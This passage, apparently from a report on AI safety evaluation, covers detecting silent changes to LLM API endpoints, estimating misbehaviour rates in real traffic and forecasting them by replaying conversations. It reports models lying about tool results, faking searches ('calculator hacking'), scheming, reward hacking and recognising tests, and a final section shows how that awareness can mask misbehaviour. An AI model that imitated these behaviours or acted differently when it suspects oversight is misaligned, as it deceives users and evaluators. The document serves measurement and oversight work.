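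A large distance doesn't mean the model has got worse. On programming tasks, distance explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. Some of the largest distances were between endpoints that both failed nearly every task, but in different ways.

Repeated monitoring also needs a way to combine the evidence from many tests, since an hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at each check, measures a similar distance from a baseline and accumulates evidence from one check to the next. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model version, a new serving program and reduced precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

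### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20. A one-token reply can then include up to 20 precise numbers, which carry far more information than the token itself.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token back. The log-probabilities reported for candidate tokens vary slightly between identical requests, because other requests on the server affect the rounding, so a single pair of replies can't show whether the model has changed. The evaluator collects perhaps ten replies at each date and averages the log-probability of each token. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two dates' values, averaged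 across tokens. For example, if one token moves from −0.70 to −0.74 and another from −1.20 to −1.14, the statistic is 0.05. The evaluator again splits the pooled replies at random to check whether a difference of that size is unusual.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only when the statistic exceeded the endpoint's recent average by 12 standard deviations, but nobody confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens into text.

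None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o showed no change from June to December 2025, yet it returned 129 different system fingerprints the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that most new fingerprints come with little change in the output.

The method's main drawback is limited access. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned log-probabilities. Access can also become more restricted, as it did in September 2025, when requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to fail unless they allowed at least 16 tokens of output.

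### B3IT: prompts with tied first tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which achieves similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely next token.

A model gives each possible token a score. If the scores of the top two differ by Δ, and the rest are far behind, the model picks the first with probability

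p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where T is the temperature. The table shows what happens to p when a small change in the model raises Δ by 0.05.

| Gap between the top two scores | p at temperature 1 | p at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A tie: from 0 to 0.05 | 50% to 51.2% | 50% to 99.3% |
| A clear favourite: from 2 to 2.05 | 88.1% to 88.6% | Stays at 100% |

At temperature 1, an evaluator would need thousands of samples to notice either change. At 0.01, the tied prompt goes from an even split between two outputs to almost always producing the same one, so a few samples are enough to detect the change.

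If the gap changes by a small amount δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one sample is (δ/T)² × p(1 − p). When there is a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. Low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive to small changes and all other prompts useless for detecting them.

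In exact arithmetic, ties would almost never occur. They are common in practice because computers round the scores, and because the rounding varies with the load on the server. The procedure for finding and using them is simple:

1. Make a list of very short prompts, ideally of one token each.
2. Send each prompt three times at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and look at the first token of each reply.
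3. Keep any prompt that produced at least two different tokens, and stop after finding five.
4. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and store how often each token appears.
5. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the tokens with the stored shares.

The simplest comparison raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not the other. A graded version works better with small samples. For each prompt, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between each token's old and new share of the replies, adds these up and halves the total, which gives the total variation distance. If two tokens each had a 50% share in the stored sample and all three new replies are one of those tokens, the distance is 0.5. If the new replies split two to one between them, it is 0.17. The evaluator then averages the distances over the five prompts.

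### Why one tied prompt is not enough

If a prompt is evenly tied between two replies, three requests will all return the same reply with probability 2 × (½)³, or ¼, even if the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who searches for ties by sending each prompt three times will therefore miss a quarter of them. This does little harm because there are plenty of candidates, and a fourth request per prompt would be worth sending only if more than three quarters of the candidates were tied.

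In monitoring, the same coincidence produces false alarms. With one prompt, an unchanged model would appear to have lost its tie at one check in four. With five prompts, any of which can raise the alarm, at least one would appear to have lost its tie at 76% of checks. Averaging the distances across prompts solves the problem. For five evenly tied prompts on an unchanged model, the average reaches 0.5 only if all five appear to lose their ties at once, which has a probability of (¼)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

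An evaluator who checks every hour would still get eight or nine such false alarms a year, so they should also require the shift to last. In their live study, Chauvin and colleagues checked once a day and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. If the noise on different days were independent, the probability of false alarms on four days in a row would be about one in a trillion. Real noise is less independent than that, because a busy week could tilt the same ties every day.

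The rule would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which OpenAI began to undo within three days of finishing the rollout. It can also miss small lasting changes. If five even ties each collapse to one of their old tokens, the average distance is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. The rule is therefore most reliable when a new model produces tokens that the old one never did.

### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

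To compare detectors, the log-probability study introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that alters open-weight models by known amounts. It fine-tunes them for as little as one step, deletes a fraction of their weights or adds random noise. Each detector compares the original model with itself and with each altered copy. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

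The first three rows of the table come from the log-probability study and the last two from the B3IT study, which used more models and a wider range of changes. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Models altered | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 5 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 5 | 0.878 | $332 |
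| Model equality testing | 5 | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | 9 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature 0 | 9 | 0.88 | $67 |

The first and fourth costs are about the same per request. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so the evidence builds up over many hours, while the $2.20 pays for a complete B3IT check of 15 requests every hour. On a budget of $2.20, model equality testing at temperature 0 reached an AUC of only 0.61.

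The algebra questions were nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the newer method's clear advantage is its lower price. Daily-Bench, an earlier attempt to monitor APIs with a full benchmark, stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

B3IT still detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Most safety evaluators don't need that much sensitivity, and model equality testing scored low partly because many of the changes were so small. The altered models had at most 9 billion parameters. Every change was to the weights, so TinyChange gives no evidence about how well these methods detect a new filter or a different system prompt.

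### The live run on 53 endpoints

For the live study, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 commercial endpoints for tied prompts and found at least one on 53. They monitored those 53 endpoints for 23 days. Hourly checks would have cost only $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, because most of the models were cheap.

Eight endpoints showed a persistent change, and a provider's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer one on 23 January, so Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same, but this is a guess. The remaining five changes have no known explanation.

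Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often hosted models change in general.

The confirmed case shows how little a detector reveals about the kind of change. Together's documentation describes the two Mistral models as belonging to the same lineage. Its policy is not to redirect requests automatically if the new model behaves very differently or if a change in safety policy noticeably affects its outputs, so the company presumably thought this replacement was mild enough to redirect. Checking that judgement would require a test such as a battery of harmful requests, because B3IT can't show how the model's behaviour changed.

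### Where the detectors fail

In a larger search at temperature 0, 29 of 131 endpoints had no usable tied prompt. The result can depend on the host as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of tied prompts on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none were found on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. Endpoints that don't let users set a low temperature are also a problem, because ties lose their special sensitivity at ordinary temperatures.

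**Hidden reasoning.** If a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning. The evaluator can sometimes switch reasoning off, or read that first token if the API returns it. Neither was possible for two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon's service, so B3IT could not monitor them. This limit matters more for leading commercial models, many of which now reason by default and show users only a summary.

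Hardware changes can also raise alarms. In December 2025 the monitor that Leshin and colleagues built flagged a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct because the outputs had changed, but the change may not have affected safety. A month earlier, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at another host, DeepInfra, had raised an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint stayed stable. An evaluator can't use the alarms to decide when to run further tests on an endpoint that unsteady.

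A provider may also send only some requests to a different model. If it diverts 2% of them, a B3IT check of 15 requests will usually include none of the diverted ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by examining individual answers. It explains that an honest change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers slightly, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model.

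The most serious gap for safety work is that a one-letter prompt never triggers a filter for harmful content. A detector that checks only the first token of replies to harmless prompts could easily miss a new filter like the one on Anthropic's Fable 5. It could also miss a setting that makes answers end sooner.

Changes in a product may not reach the endpoint at all. The three that degraded Claude Code, for example, left Anthropic's API unaffected.

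A provider trying to hide a change could recognise the probes and send them to the old model. One-letter prompts that arrive every hour are easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping others private and replacing them regularly. If the private prompts show a change and the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. They also recommend making the requests resemble ordinary traffic. Proof that a determined provider couldn't fake would require special hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the configuration, and only the provider can install that hardware.

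### From an alarm to a behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues intended log-probability tracking as a first stage that runs often and triggers more thorough investigation, and B3IT can be used the same way. After an alarm, the evaluator should first repeat the check with new samples, preferably from a second account or region, to rule out a local fault. The evaluator should then record the times of the last normal check and the first abnormal one in the change register, because the change happened between them. If checks run daily, the evaluator only needs to search about a day of the provider's changelog.

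After an alarm, the evaluator reruns the behavioural batteries with the same questions, grader and settings as in the last reading. The evaluator also needs to take readings before any alarm, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model by the time the alarm is raised, leaving nothing to compare the new results with. If the detector raises three alarms a year, an evaluator who also tests monthly takes 15 readings a year, compared with 365 for daily testing, and still learns of most model changes within days.

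If the batteries show no significant difference, the evaluator should report the equivalence bound rather than call the change harmless. A small distance measured by the detector does not justify skipping the batteries, because distance is only loosely related to performance and may be no better related to safety.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to follow a similar sequence. If outputs shifted on a large fixed set of prompts, the provider would have to update its documentation. A significant change in refusals on a fixed safety battery, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Providers would also have to disclose changes to filters, system prompts and routing within a fixed period, even if no one had detected a difference. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

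The detector needs a new baseline after every confirmed change. B3IT has to search for new prompts, because a prompt that ties on one model is hardly more likely than any other to tie on a different one. This search takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. The monitor from Leshin and colleagues uses the same prompts for every model, so the evaluator can make the latest sample the new baseline. The monthly readings should continue even if the detector finds no change, since they can include the harmful requests and long answers that a one-token check leaves out.

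## Estimating how often misbehaviour occurs in real use

A set of test prompts can show that a system has become more willing to give harmful help, but not how many people receive it. That also depends on how often people ask and how they word their requests. To find out, the evaluator grades a sample of real replies and reports the rate of bad ones, usually per 100,000 replies.

A reported rate needs a stated denominator, such as messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages do. Switching from messages to users between reports would therefore appear to show a sevenfold rise.

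### Why hard prompts cannot supply the rate

Developers often test models on prompts chosen because they are difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of those about hate, but only 0.039% of its replies in real use were hateful. The failure rate on such a set depends mainly on how hard the prompts are.

The direction of change on hard prompts isn't a reliable guide either. The table uses figures from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI.

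| Category and releases | Hard prompts failed | Bad replies per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

Results on the hard prompts about sexual content improved, while the models' behaviour in this area got worse in real use. No model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts revealed no differences between models.

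Hard prompts can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental-health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually do better on such cases even if it is no safer overall, because it fails on different ones. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, failures on OpenAI's hard mental-health conversations fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while OpenAI estimated the reduction in real traffic at 65%. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reductions were 94% on the hard test and about 80% in real traffic. But for self-harm, the reduction was slightly smaller on the hard test (61%) than in real traffic (65%).

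### How many replies to grade

The simplest sample gives every reply the same chance of selection. An evaluator who instead picks conversations at random and grades one reply from each will under-represent replies from long conversations, and has to correct for this by weighting each graded reply by the number of replies in its conversation.

If a sample of n replies contains no bad ones, the true rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

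r ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100,000 replies with no misbehaviour, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. With that many messages, a rate of 3 per 100,000 would mean about 75,000 bad replies a day.

Detecting a change takes more replies than ruling out a high rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from r₁ to r₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

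n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

replies in each period. For a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, this gives 7.84 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000. The evaluator would expect around 24 cases in the first period and 47 in the second.

Detecting a doubling takes about 24 expected cases in the first period, however rare the behaviour is, so rarer behaviours require more replies. A rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 needs 2.35 million replies per period. Smaller relative changes require more cases. A rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 needs about 784,000 replies per period, or about 78 expected cases in the first. The formula assumes that cases occur independently. If one user extracts forty harmful replies in an evening, the evaluator should count them as little more than one case when calculating the uncertainty.

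At the price Li gives for a strong grader, grading 235,000 short replies costs about $370. Long conversations cost more to grade, but an operator can afford to do this every month. Grader mistakes and behaviours much rarer than this are harder problems than cost.

### Sampling more where misbehaviour is likely

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, samples some groups more heavily and corrects for this with the weights described earlier. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a system's 10 million replies are bad, which is 10 per 100,000. A filter that needs little compute marks 1% of the replies as risky, and these include 800 of the bad ones. The rate of bad replies is 0.8% in the risky group and about 2 per 100,000 in the rest. The evaluator has the budget to grade 100,000 replies.

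| Risky replies graded | Other replies graded | Bad replies expected in the sample | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (simple random sample) | 99,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 401 | 2.0 |
| 17,000 | 83,000 | 138 | 1.7 |

The split in the last row is close to the best possible one, in which the number of replies graded from each group is proportional to the group's share of traffic times the square root of its rate of bad replies. This split finds far fewer bad replies than an even split but gives a more precise estimate. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one or two bad replies among the 83,000, each of which represents about 120 bad replies in the traffic. If the sample from this group contained no bad replies, the group's rate could still be as high as 3.6 per 100,000.

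Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used risk-weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores or more views are more likely to be selected. An AI model then labels the selected items without using the score, and weighting corrects for the uneven selection.

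This increased the share of violating items in three samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. The estimates did not necessarily become more precise by the same factors, as the example above shows. A better guide is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. If the weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, it is approximately

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² ÷ (a₁² + a₂² + …)

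Dobi and colleagues report this figure on their dashboards. When Pinterest replaces the safety model, they calculate the estimate twice, once with the old model's risk scores and once with the new model's. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error, because a worse risk score should make the estimate noisier but not biased.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5–6.5% of the average rate. More labels don't always make the series steadier. Dobi and colleagues found that much of the day-to-day variation came from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people were viewing, and a larger sample reduces neither.

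Chatbot operators can use the same approach. OpenAI combines simple classifiers with reasoning models in a tool called LASER, which picks out conversations worth grading. To estimate the rate of misbehaviour with a tool like this, the operator must also grade some conversations that the tool did not pick.

For much rarer behaviour, researchers are developing methods that don't require waiting for cases to appear. The weighted-ensemble method drops some replies partway through, uses the computing time on those heading towards the rare behaviour, and reweights the results to keep the estimate valid. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, which requires access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* extrapolates from how likely various prompts are to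 produce harmful replies. These methods can estimate how likely a model is to misbehave on particular prompts, but the evaluator still has to know how often such prompts occur in traffic.

### When false flags outnumber real cases

Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate m, in which the grader catches a fraction s of bad replies and wrongly flags a fraction f of good ones, gives the true rate:

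r = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

The evaluator estimates s and f by having people label some of the same replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. The correction works well for common behaviours. In one of the paper's examples, a grader marked 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 human labels gave an interval 10 percentage points wide.

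The correction is unreliable for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, s is 90% and f is 1%, the grader flags 1,009 replies per 100,000, and only nine of them are bad. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the evaluator believes f is 1% but it is really 1.05%, the corrected rate is 66 per 100,000 instead of 10, and if it is really 0.95%, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate f precisely enough, with a standard error of 2 per 100,000, the evaluator would need human labels on about 25 million good replies.

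Having people check the flagged replies takes much less work. In a sample of 100,000, they would read about 1,000 and confirm nine. This removes the false flags but doesn't find the bad replies the grader missed, so nine per 100,000 is a lower bound. Dividing by s gives an estimate of the full rate, but s has to be estimated from bad replies collected some other way, and those may be easier to recognise than the ones the grader missed in real traffic.

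The UK AI Security Institute took a similar approach in July 2026 when it looked for cheating by AI models in its tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false flags, checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and reported the results as lower bounds.

Human labels have their own errors. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so two panels could report quite different rates of misbehaviour for the same replies.

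The evaluator should also measure s and f again for each new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI grader mark biology answers from two models. The difference s − f, which measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse the result, and in one case this ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about different kinds of cases, and estimates the grader's errors separately for each kind. In a stratified sample, the evaluator can do this for the risky group and the rest.

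### Replaying conversations with the next model

Sampling real traffic gives a rate only after people have received the bad replies. To estimate the rate before a release, OpenAI replays recent conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation and published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete everything after it.
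2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader prompt for each kind, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

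Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, lying about tool results and encouraging delusions. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those.

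The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so its false flags appear in both. A forecast can therefore match the outcome even if both are well above the true rate.

### How good the forecasts were

When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). This comparison covers only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI had hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts made no prediction. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right in nine and the hard prompts in seven, so the gap was much smaller. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

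The forecasts were often close to the actual rates. Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
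| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate tripled when it had been forecast to fall.

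Overall, deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and the test on the average score showed no advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly when a rate changes a lot. The better argument for deployment simulation is that it can predict a rise, which assuming no change never can. It correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

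Calling these results predictions also needs some qualification. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The figures above come from the new forecasts, and the researchers corrected two errors in the comparison data after they knew the outcomes. The original forecasts were not significantly better than either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or last period's rates (p = 0.64).

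Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations showed that the method would have found it before release. Calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so this is limited evidence that the audit would find others. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 3 per 100,000 conversations, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. Because an audit could easily miss a single case, this bound requires seven times as many conversations as the rule of three suggests.

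### An unfaithful simulation or different conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 again, after its release, on openings from its own conversations:

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in the second replay) × (rate in the second replay ÷ real rate)

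The forecast and the second replay use the same model and simulation, so their ratio shows the effect of the changed conversations. The second replay and real use involve the same model and kinds of conversation, so their ratio shows the error from the simulation. If the forecast is 12 per 100,000, the second replay gives 15 and the real rate is 30, the changed conversations put the forecast 20% below the second replay, and the simulation put the second replay 50% below the real rate. The two errors can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful.

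Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it.

An evaluator can check the simulation before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations, which should reproduce its real rates. GPT-5.2, for example, produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 in replay, but its real rate was 56.0. If the simulation underestimates GPT-5.4 by the same factor, multiplying its forecast by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to its replay rate should correct it. This raises the harassment forecast from 36.5 to 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. But the same method makes the forecast for sexual content worse, moving it from 92 to 81 when the real rate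 was 110, so the correction needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Changes in conversations are harder to deal with, because a new tool or a news event can bring requests not found in any past conversation. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent traffic would help, partly because misbehaviour rates also varied a lot within each deployment.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. OpenAI still relies on hard prompts and expert testers to find such rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that representative samples preserve the true rate of a behaviour but contain too few rare events, whereas adversarial testing finds those events but does not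 show how often they occur in real use.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder for agents, which search files, run code and send network requests. The files have changed by the time of the replay, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. To keep the made-up responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of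 it, which is about what guessing would give.

This result shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, but a stronger model might. The researchers also chose sessions for which they had the complete code, which are probably easier to simulate. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in these replays as in the real sessions, roughly within the margin of error, which is a more useful check for estimating rates. In the same kind of replay before its release, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

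### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by volunteers in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the real rates in ChatGPT.

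Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the real rate, although the original conversations were with much older models.

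Forecasts based on WildChat are much less accurate for agentic behaviours, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six most relevant categories as for the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of this difference, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so a model has little opportunity to misuse tools in them. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT rather than a coding agent, so the study didn't test WildChat on the hardest cases.

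Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error on misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the answer leaves out doubts that may appear only in the reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat openings with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two methods' rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97). Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and evading oversight, which ordinary WildChat conversations seldom elicit. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may partly reflect general quality,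 such as how well a model handles uncertainty. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the grader barely changed the order, but o3 could have the same bias.

WildChat's age is partly an advantage for longitudinal work. An outsider who replays the same conversation openings every quarter holds the traffic mix constant, so a change in the measured rate of misbehaviour must come from the system or the grader. But the rate will gradually become less representative of real use, and developers may train on these conversations because they are public.

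### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results misleading if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing and oversight in three ways. First, they showed a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether the conversation came from a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. Third, they searched for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

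| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developers' or users' wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The 26.8% comes mostly from one set of tests, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. That set made up more than half the sample, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of the set's runs. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 sets. The first column also measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, not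 what it was thinking about as it worked.

On all three measures, replay was much closer to real use than the tests were, because real people wrote the messages. For agents, the simulated tools also have to be convincing, since inconsistent responses can reveal the test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Growing awareness can make a series of fixed probes look safer than the system really is. Let a be the share of probes that the model recognises as tests. If it misbehaves at rate q₁ on those it recognises and at rate q₀ on the others, the measured rate is

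a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Suppose q₁ is 1% and q₀ is 4%, and that the model almost never suspects a test in real use. If the next release recognises 80% of the probes instead of 30%, the measured rate falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. The evaluator would report that misbehaviour had roughly halved, although the rate in real use would still be about 4%. Repeating the probes on the old model would not reveal the error, because the old model still recognises only 30% of them.

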